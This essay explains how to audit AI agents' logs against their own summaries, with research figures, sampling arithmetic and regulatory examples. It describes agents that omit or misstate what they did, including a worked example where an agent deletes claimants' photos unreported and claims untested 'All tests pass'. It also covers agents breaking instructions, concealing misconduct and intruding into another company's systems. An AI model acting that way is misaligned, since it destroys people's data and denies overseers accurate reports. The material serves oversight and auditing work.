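Most people read only the first layer of an explanation, so what they know about a decision depends on how well that layer matches the log. In many products, that layer is the AI's own account of its decision. The handler who refused the claim for the ruined floor saw little beyond such an account.

### How much a self-report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured what self-reports omit in a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls. A language model split each self-report into claims. Fixed rules and a language model then matched each claim to no more than one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matches:

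**omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions)**

Suppose the insurer asks a coding agent to repair the document reader that returned only one page. The agent takes ten actions and reports, "I found a page limit in the settings, removed it and restarted the reader. All tests pass."

| Action in the log | Matching claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Opens the reader's code | None |
| 2. Opens the settings | "found a page limit in the settings" |
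| 3. Searches for other programs that use the limit | None |
| 4. Tries to back up the settings, but the disk is full | None |
| 5. Deletes a folder of claimants' photos to make room | None |
| 6. Backs up the settings | None |
| 7. Removes the limit | "removed it" |
| 8. Opens the test file | None |
| 9. Restarts the reader | "restarted the reader" |
| 10. Checks that the reader is running | None |

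Three of the ten logged actions have a matching claim in the summary, so omission is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The claim "All tests pass" matches no logged action, because the agent opened the test file but never ran a test.

In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so a report mentioned roughly one action in eleven. Much of this is because reports are far shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so even four accurate claims about 59 actions leave omission at 1 − 4/59 = 0.93 or higher. For example, "I opened all 12 test files" would match one of those 12 actions and leave the other 11 unmatched.

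High omission isn't a fault in itself, because a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few people would read it. The measure also gives every action equal weight. If the agent had reported deleting the photos instead of restarting the reader, omission would still be 0.7, but the insurer would know it had lost files that its log entries point to. An omission matters if the missing fact would change what the reader does next. The report can therefore leave out the search in action 3, but it should mention anything irreversible, any payment or message to an outsider, any departure from the instructions, and any evidence that was missing or incomplete.

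Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the self-report and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the reconstructions using F1, which combines how much of the reconstruction is correct with how much of the log it covers. The average score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. If every reconstructed action were correct, however, a score of 0.2 would mean that the model had recovered only about 11% of the actions.

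Omissions in a report also do little to predict whether developers will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where they did.

### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, and their reports can resemble the plan more than the work. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and test it. It reads the file, edits it twice and never tests it, but reports reading, editing and testing. All three reported steps appear in the plan in that order, but only two appear in the log. On the index that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use, this report scores 3/3 − 2/3 = +0.33. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and a negative score means the opposite.

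Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the score rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions that departed furthest, reports tended to be closer to the plan than to the work.

Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The positive scores at the far end are better evidence of drift. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the rise comes from the calculation alone.

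If the drift is real, summaries are most likely to mislead readers when an agent departs from its plan. An agent that planned to open the four photos but skipped them could easily write that it had checked them.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

1. Split the summary into claims that each assert one thing.
2. Match each claim to the log. A claim about an action needs an entry that records the action and a result that fits the claim. A claim that the agent did *not* do something fails if any entry contradicts it. A claim about an outcome needs an entry in which the outcome was tested.
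3. Mark the claims that the log does not support, and display the marks next to the summary.
4. Search the log for consequential actions and missing evidence that no claim mentions.

For the closing message about the ruined floor, the first three steps give this result:

| Claim | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checked the policy. | Entry 3: a policy lookup that returned both clauses | Supported |
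| It checked the photos. | Entry 1: four photos received; no entry for opening them | Unsupported |
| It checked the plumber's report. | Entry 1: two pages received; entry 4: text of one page | Partly supported |
| The damage is gradual. | Entry 4: staining "probably of some age"; nothing on when the leak began | Unsupported |
| Clause 4.2 applies. | Depends on the previous claim | Unsupported |

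A hurried checker who looked only at entry 4 would mark the third claim as supported.

Outcome claims need the most care, and they made up 32% of the claims in the coding sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched test files but ran no tests. The tests may have run somewhere the log does not cover, so the mark should read "no test in the log" rather than "false".

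Step 4 is hard to automate with a list of suspicious words. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found 65 unsafe actions in the traces of agents that wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. Three quarters were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77% of them. In one case, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved. The researchers used two language models to identify unsafe actions, and the models' answers differed more on this than on the other questions, so the count of 65 is approximate.

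In the same study, the agent never noticed its first mistake in 38.5% of the runs where one could be identified, so agents can't be relied on to report their own errors. Reading the end of the trace doesn't help much either, because 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

### A checker that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had hoped to measure how many claims the log did not support. For the claims that fixed rules could not settle, they asked a language model to decide, and then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand:

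| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model's verdicts matched the hand check on 55 of the 99 claims, when chance alone would have produced about 45 matches. Most of the disagreements favoured the agent, with the model accepting 37 of the 63 claims that the hand check found unsupported. An insurer that relied on such a checker would tell its handlers that more than half of the unsupported claims were supported.

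The researchers reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Leniency distorts the omission figure less, because extra matches can only make reports look more complete than they are. The model's other main task, extracting the steps of a plan from the agent's text, passed its check. The failed check covered only one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with one set of instructions. A stronger model may do better, but an insurer would have to test it on the insurer's own records. A sample of 99 claims is small enough to check in a day or two.

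### Using language models to read many logs

Even a reliable procedure takes minutes per summary, which is too slow for 20,000 claims a month. Language models can read far more. They can search for every claimant who complained of a missing page, whatever words the claimants used, and group refusals by the agent's stated reason, which may reveal a pattern nobody thought to look for. They can also flag records that break a written rule, or try to find the step where a task went wrong. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists open-source tools for analysing agents' behaviour and diagnosing their failures.

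In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They then checked 2,184 of the runs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to apply written rules to transcripts, and found behaviour that the scores didn't show. In simulated airline bookings, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000, and another refunded $200 where its instructions allowed $100. In eight cases, agents on a web-research benchmark came across the answer to a test question online.

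Reading the logs also showed that the official agent program for the airline benchmark contained real test questions among its worked examples. The scores alone would not have revealed this. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with the program and had to discard the results.

Their findings about causes are weaker. On two benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. On the web-research benchmark, however, the tool flagged such violations in 67% of failures and 45% of successes, so breaking an instruction often did not prevent success. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether correcting a flagged error would have led to success or just to another error.

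They checked three samples of flags by hand and found that 87% of 49, all of 31 and 94% of 36 were correct. They did not measure how many cases the tool missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts in which it had found nothing. A flag therefore usually deserves attention, but an unflagged transcript may still have problems.

### Finding the decisions a user should check

A newer benchmark, from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can pick out the few decisions in a long task that a person should check. It uses three sets of 100 software examples. Eight models read either the original material or a version in which ordinary software had grouped related evidence and linked it to its sources. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the range across the eight models.

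| Test | What the model has to find | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Choices in the code that incomplete instructions left open | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Changes that contradict the instructions although the existing tests pass | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | The decision to which a real user later objected | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

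FeedbackTrace is closest to the insurer's problem because its examples come from real sessions that the researchers cut off just before the user complained. The best model scored only about half of the available points. Longer examples were harder. On average, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of examples, but in only 42% of the longest third.

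The test may understate what models can do, since a model gets no credit for finding a different decision that also deserved a check. Two language models graded the answers, and one is from the same family as a tested model, which might have raised that model's scores.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the checks of a connection to an outside service had passed because the program reused a stored response. With the added review, Codex for the first time told the user that nobody had verified the live connection. Five chosen cases can't show how often the review would work, but this one is a good example of an outcome claim that no real test supported.

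### Finding the step that caused a failure

Models can also try to locate the step that made a task fail, which researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks in which several agents worked together. Three experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. They needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers.

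The researchers gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in halves, narrowing the search each time. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing, averaged the same way.

Results have improved considerably since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply asked newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to find the step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Liao, Zhai and colleagues kept GPT-4o but first had it trace how information passed from one step to the next, to separate the original error from its later symptoms (*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Jiang, Lin and colleagues started from the user's complaint, or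 a description of the failure if there was no complaint, and worked backwards (*SIRCA*, 2026).

| Study and method | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, random guess | 19% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o reading step by step | 15% | 9% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five newer models, plain request | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o tracing the error | 50% | 33% |
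| Jiang and colleagues, five newer models working backwards | 40–52% | 22–31% |

All these figures are for readers that did not know the correct answer to the task. The special methods do not clearly beat a plain request to a newer model. Judging by the percentages they report, Zheng and colleagues used only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the best result on long logs, 39%, is 11 out of 28.

Errors that arise naturally in long tasks are no easier to find. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models, and the best found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. A much smaller model did better after the researchers trained it on labelled traces, which suggests the skill can be learned from examples.

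Some high scores elsewhere are misleading. In Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, researchers plant an error in each run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that reads one step at a time finds the planted error in 95–100% of runs from two agent systems. In one of these systems, the agent's reasoning stops after the planted error, so choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that one of the original Who&When methods, run with a small model, did no better than a rule based on a step's position. The insurer should look for similar giveaways in its seeded errors. If every seeded claim lacks an attachment that real claims have, a model or a handler can spot the test without checking the decision.

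A model that rarely identifies the exact step can still save an investigator time. On the long logs, GPT-4o found the exact step only 4% of the time when it read the whole log at once, but came within five steps 43% of the time. An investigator could start at the step it picked and check five steps on either side, reading eleven steps instead of a hundred. All the methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, though they were less accurate on individual cases. That may be enough for an auditor to decide which component to repair first, but it doesn't tell a claimant what happened to her claim.

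The investigator still has to use a rerun to test any step that a model identifies as the cause. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) also points out that the real cause may lie in reasoning that the model's supplier does not disclose, in which case the log contains only the effects of that reasoning.

### Checking the model that reads the log

A model is useful here because it can read every record. Suppose it reads all 20,000 of the insurer's monthly records and flags 60% of the 400 wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones. Of the 828 flags, 240 are real errors. If each flag points to specific log entries and a handler can check it in two minutes, checking them all takes about 28 hours, or seven minutes per error found. People reading records without such help take about 12 hours per error.

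But 160 wrong decisions have no flag. The chance that an unflagged decision is wrong has fallen from 2% to 0.8%, and a handler who treats the absence of a flag as approval will look at these claims even less than before. Checking only the flagged claims cannot reveal the missed errors. If a model flagged only 25 claims, 23 of them correctly, 92% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 377 errors. To estimate how many errors the model misses, the insurer has to test it with seeded errors or have people read some of the records it did not flag.

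The model's output also needs links to the log so that the handler can check it instead of having to trust it. *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that tests hypotheses on large sets of traces, requires an exact quotation and a trace ID for each piece of evidence, and forbids general conclusions from comparisons of fewer than 20 traces. Jiang and colleagues go further by using ordinary software to check each quotation in the user's complaint. The software rejects a quotation if its words are not in the step cited in the model's output.

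This check catches invented evidence but not misread evidence. "Staining around the joint, probably of some age" is a genuine quotation from entry 4, but it does not show that the leak was gradual. Sun and colleagues found the same gap in SilentSwap. With organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for describing what had changed stayed at 0.60.

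A second model may also repeat the first one's mistake if it reads only the one page of text that the document reader returned. Like the investigator's reruns, it needs the original attachments, or at least the entry that lists them. The insurer can compare two page counts without a language model.

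## Assigning readers when users will not read

A log can protect people who never read it, or even know it exists, as long as someone else reads it. If one reviewer notices that the document reader returned only half of a plumber's report, the insurer can search the whole log for the same mismatch and correct every claim it affected. In the invented figures, that would correct about 30 wrong refusals a month.

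Claimants have little reason to do this reading for one another, since most of the expected benefit goes to people other than the reader. The insurer can secure that benefit by paying somebody to read, and it has several ways to choose what that person reads:

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Reading time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after a complaint | Errors that the person affected notices and contests | Wrong payments, and wrong refusals that claimants accept | 30 minutes |
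| Random sampling | Every kind of error, in proportion to how common it is | Rare faults, often for months | 12.5 hours |
| Sampling weighted by risk | Errors in the places where somebody expects them | Faults that nobody foresaw | 2.5 hours, if reviewers read only refusals |
| Outside audit | Faults that the organisation overlooked or would rather not report | Faults that arise after the audit | Depends on the sample |
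| Access for researchers and journalists | Patterns across many decisions or companies | Errors in single decisions, if the data leave out the evidence | Depends on the data |

To calculate the times, we assumed that each record takes six minutes and that reviewers recognise 40% of errors. For the first row, we also assumed that 150 refused claimants complain each month and that half of them are right.

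Reviewing complaints is a quick way to find errors because the person affected has already done some of the checking. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, users can take a platform's decision about their content to an independent dispute body. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. Platforms are probably wrong less often than that overall, since people with a good case are more likely to complain. Complaints also reveal little about the errors nobody contests. If 75 of the 300 wrongly refused claimants complain to the insurer, the other 225 do not, and nobody complains about the 100 wrong payments.

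### How many records to sample

Random sampling reaches the decisions that nobody complains about. Suppose a share *p* of all decisions is wrong. One record drawn at random belongs to a correct decision with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* records all do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, the reviewer needs enough records to bring that probability down to 5%:

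**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

If 2% of decisions are wrong, *n* is −2.996 ÷ −0.0202 = 148.3, which rounds up to 149. But a reviewer who recognises only 40% of errors will recognise one in 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8% of records, which raises *n* to 373.

| Sample and target | Share wrong | Records and hours if reviewers recognise every error | Records and hours if they recognise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
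| All claims, any error | 2% | 149 (14.9 hours) | 373 (37.3 hours) |
| Refusals only, any error | 10% | 29 (2.9 hours) | 74 (7.4 hours) |
| All claims, the missing-page fault only | 0.15% | 1,996 (199.6 hours) | 4,992 (499.2 hours) |

For small error rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer.

Random sampling is slow to find a particular rare fault, as the last row suggests. If the insurer reads 373 random records a month, it has about a 20% chance each month of recognising the missing page and a 93% chance over a year. By the end of that year, the fault would have affected about 360 claimants.

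The sample also gives each claimant very little direct protection. The chance that reviewers will read a particular wrong refusal and recognise the error is 373 ÷ 20,000 × 0.4, or about 0.75%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from correcting faults that many claims share. A one-off mistake will probably stand unless the claimant complains.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the same two quantities to estimate an auditor's chance of finding a deficient data protection control. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and detects a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 0.8 × 8 ÷ 20 = 32% chance of catching a given deficient one. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to 68.6%. The paper recommends better detection or better-targeted inspections rather than more auditors. In the formula, doubling the number of inspections helps as much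 as doubling the detection rate, so the advice depends on which is cheaper. If training raised the detection rate of the insurer's reviewers from 40% to 60%, they would need 249 records instead of 373 and would save about 12 hours a month.

Finding one error is much easier than estimating how many there are. If 2% of records contain errors, a perfect reviewer would find about three in a sample of 149, on average. But after finding three, the insurer would know only that the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. Estimating a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 records, or 300 hours. The insurer can use the smaller sample to detect errors, but it would be a mistake to publish the result as an error rate.

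A sample with no reported errors is also easy to misread, because the reviewer may have missed some. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 149 records, the insurer can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of its decisions are wrong. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the insurer can be equally confident only that fewer than 5% are wrong.

### Testing the reviewers

All these calculations depend on the detection rate, which the insurer can measure by adding claims with known errors to the reviewers' sample. Suppose it mixes 50 of these seeded claims with 1,000 real ones and doesn't tell the reviewers which claims are seeded. The reviewers report 20 of the seeded errors and 8 errors in the real claims. Their detection rate is 20 ÷ 50 = 40%, so the real claims probably contain about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 errors, or 2%. Without the seeded claims, the insurer would have reported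 an error rate of 0.8%.

This estimate is rough. With 20 out of 50 found, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 55%, which would put the number of real errors between about 15 and 31. The count of eight is also subject to chance, which adds to the uncertainty.

The average detection rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reviewers caught 18 of the 20 seeded claims with a missing page, but only two of the 30 in which the agent had misread a date. Their average is 40%, but they catch 90% of missing pages and 7% of misread dates. If all eight real errors they reported were misread dates, the sample would probably contain about 120 errors of that kind. The insurer should therefore seed several kinds of error, based on real past mistakes, and report a detection rate for each.

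In routine sampling, a second reviewer should read different records from the first. Two people who each recognise 40% of errors, independently of each other, will together recognise 64% if they read the same records. They then need only 233 records for a 95% chance of finding an error, but reading each one twice takes 46.6 hours, compared with 37.3 hours for single readings. A second reading makes more sense for a complaint, where one claimant's money depends on one record.

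### Reading where errors are likely

Reviewers find errors about five times as fast when they read only refusals, but then nobody looks for wrong payments. The insurer can avoid this by reading one refusal in ten and one payment in 100:

| | Claims | Records read | Errors in the sample | Each record stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 10 claims | 300 |
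| Payments | 17,000 | 170 | 1 | 100 claims | 100 |
| Total | 20,000 | 470 | 31 | | 400 |

The reading takes 47 hours. The sample has an error rate of 31 ÷ 470 = 6.6%, which overstates the overall rate because refusals are overrepresented. Weighting each error by the number of claims its record represents corrects for this and gives 400 errors in 20,000 claims, or 2%. The payment figure is less certain because it is based on a single wrong payment, and finding a second would have doubled it.

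A language model that has read every record can also choose which ones people should check, but it can swamp reviewers with false alarms. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) argues that when people must review what an AI flags and there are too few reviewers, the AI's false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it searches.

Reviewers could check all 828 flags from the insurer's model in 28 hours. If the model flagged 10% of correct decisions instead of 3%, it would produce 2,200 flags. In the same 28 hours, reviewers would check fewer than two fifths of them and confirm about 90 errors instead of 240.

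The insurer should keep some of its reading random, however good its targeting is, because nobody can aim a search at a fault they have not thought of. Random checks may also discourage misconduct by AI agents, which Gans and Holden (2026) model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In their model, even rare audits deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts at concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance what will be audited, and the penalty can be made large enough. But if the evidence is easy to erase, no amount of auditing deters every agent.

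### Readers from outside

The insurer's own reviewers work for a company that saves money on every refusal. An outside auditor is freer to report an embarrassing fault, but the audit goes out of date when the system changes.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested models from five providers for bias in judging business pitches. Over thirteen months, founders with an elite education had an advantage in all sixteen test runs. But one model's pattern of effects changed within a year, although its name stayed the same. None of the provider contracts the study examined guaranteed a stable model or a notice period, and no provider had to tell the auditor about a change. When providers disclosed a change, they did so on a website, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers could not have seen the disclosure.

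The insurer's auditor would have the same problem with the document reader, whose update caused far more extra refusals than the new model did. An audit report should therefore list the version of every component it covers, and the insurer should compare that list with the log after each update.

Outside investigations can also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR's small team could not read them all, so it relied on AI for much of the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000. A claims record is far shorter, but any organisation that lets agents run for days should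 budget for reading their logs before something goes wrong.

Publishing an audit also doesn't ensure that people read it. The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish risk assessments and outside audits. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call these documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their publication, Tech Policy Press, built a public library of the documents with an AI assistant that finds passages and gives page references. Journalists who know what they are looking for can now compare several companies or years without reading every report in full.

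### A public database of moderation decisions

The DSA has also produced the largest public experiment in letting outsiders read decision records. When a platform restricts somebody's content, it has to give that person a statement of reasons and send a version without personal data to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database's running counter has shown 3,804,771,378 statements for a 180-day period from 367 active platforms, which had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

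That is about 21 million statements a day. Reading one day's worth at ten seconds each would take about 59,000 hours, so researchers use the database mainly to compare totals and patterns. Even the totals need careful interpretation because a few marketplaces dominate them, according to a privately run site also called *DSA Transparency Database*. It found hundreds of millions of statements a month about products that Google Shopping removed from its listings.

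Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353.12 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Other researchers have used the data to study particular events. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), for example, looked for anomalies in moderation during an election, using fields such as content type, date and use of automation.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the most thorough recent check. It compares 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the reports that the same eight platforms published about those six months. The table's two columns, which should match, show how many actions some of the platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms and conditions.

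| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The statements had other faults. The law requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay", but the median delay after a decision was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok. X submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days. It also marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, yet dated almost all of them the same day as the content, which the researchers considered implausible.

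Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out that contradiction. Outside readers may find a fault but lack the power to get it corrected.

The European Commission does have power over the platforms. It met with them and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The participants said they would cooperate to publish the most accurate data possible. It is too early to tell whether the data will improve.

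The database has a more basic limitation for checking individual decisions. Trujillo and colleagues point out that its records cannot be linked directly to specific users or pieces of content. A researcher can see that a platform removed a video for breaking its rules, but cannot watch the video and judge whether it broke them.

The stated reasons seldom help. The law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that each statement follows a schema of 35 fields, but that most cite only a breach of the platform's terms and conditions. The most frequently reported violation in the Commission's overview is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

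Brandes tested 25 real statements from the database, one per platform, to see how well they worked as decision records. He does not consider the lack of personal detail a defect, because the database is meant to provide transparency on a huge scale and has to exclude personal data. The statements sent to users, which he did not examine, may also contain more detail.

An insurer could publish monthly counts of refusals, appeals and reversals so that outsiders can check its totals. To let them check individual decisions, it would also need to share full records, which it could do by having a few researchers read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

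### Audit data that nobody requested

In the British Post Office scandal, detailed records of individual branches existed, but the people who could request them often didn't ask for them. The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, when their accounts appeared to be short of money. Those accounts were kept in Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, accepts that errors in the software could and did affect branch accounts.

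Fujitsu kept an audit trail of transactions, and the Post Office could obtain data from it through an Audit Record Query, or ARQ. Fujitsu's *Phase 4 Written Closing Submissions* (2024), addressed to the public inquiry into the scandal, name eight cases in which the Post Office apparently obtained no ARQ data. In seven of them, there is no evidence that the Post Office contacted Fujitsu directly. Fujitsu had an interest in blaming the Post Office, but for these cases it cites evidence from the inquiry's own expert, the barrister Duncan Atkinson. The inquiry chose which cases to study, so these eight don't show how often the Post Office went without ARQ data overall.

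According to Fujitsu, the Post Office in many cases would not disclose known errors in Horizon unless accused subpostmasters could give some reason to think that their own branch had been affected. This was difficult, if not impossible, with the information they had. Atkinson also found no evidence that the Post Office routinely disclosed problems found in one case to defendants in others. Assigning a reader can protect people who never open the log only if the organisation passes on what the reader finds.

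The cost of requests may also have mattered. From the end of 2002, the contract limited how many ARQs Fujitsu had to carry out each year. The Post Office paid an annual charge rather than a fee for each request, but the charge could rise if it wanted a higher limit. Several Post Office witnesses suggested that the limits had affected their investigations. Fujitsu replied that the Post Office had agreed to them and could have renegotiated them at any time. The limits can't explain every missing request, since some investigators assumed that Horizon's data were accurate.

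An insurer can prevent this by giving every claimant who disputes a decision the full record free of charge, without asking them to show what is wrong with it. If a supplier holds part of the log, the contract should not limit the number of requests about disputed decisions. Reading the log late can take far more work. By its own count, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) disclosed 2,283,717 pages to its core participants and heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, although it examined much more than the audit data.

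### Judging a log programme from outside

An outsider can learn a good deal about a log programme by asking for four things:

- **Named readers.** Somebody should be responsible for complaints, for the random sample and for the riskiest decisions, and should have the authority to reverse them. "The compliance team has access" does not identify a reader.
- **Reading hours.** The invented insurer needs about 37 hours a month just to have a good chance of recognising one error in a random sample. If it reports two hours, it is hardly looking.
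- **Detection rate.** The organisation should give the rate for each kind of seeded error and the number of seeds. Overall accuracy is no substitute. In the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its automated moderation of user content but a recall of 0.15%, which means that the system caught only about one violation in 670.
- **Decisions reversed.** The count should include similar cases that the organisation found and corrected after discovering a fault. With 373 random records, a 2% error rate and a 40% detection rate, the insurer should find about three errors a month. If it reports none for a year, either its decisions are much better than that or its reviewers are missing the mistakes.
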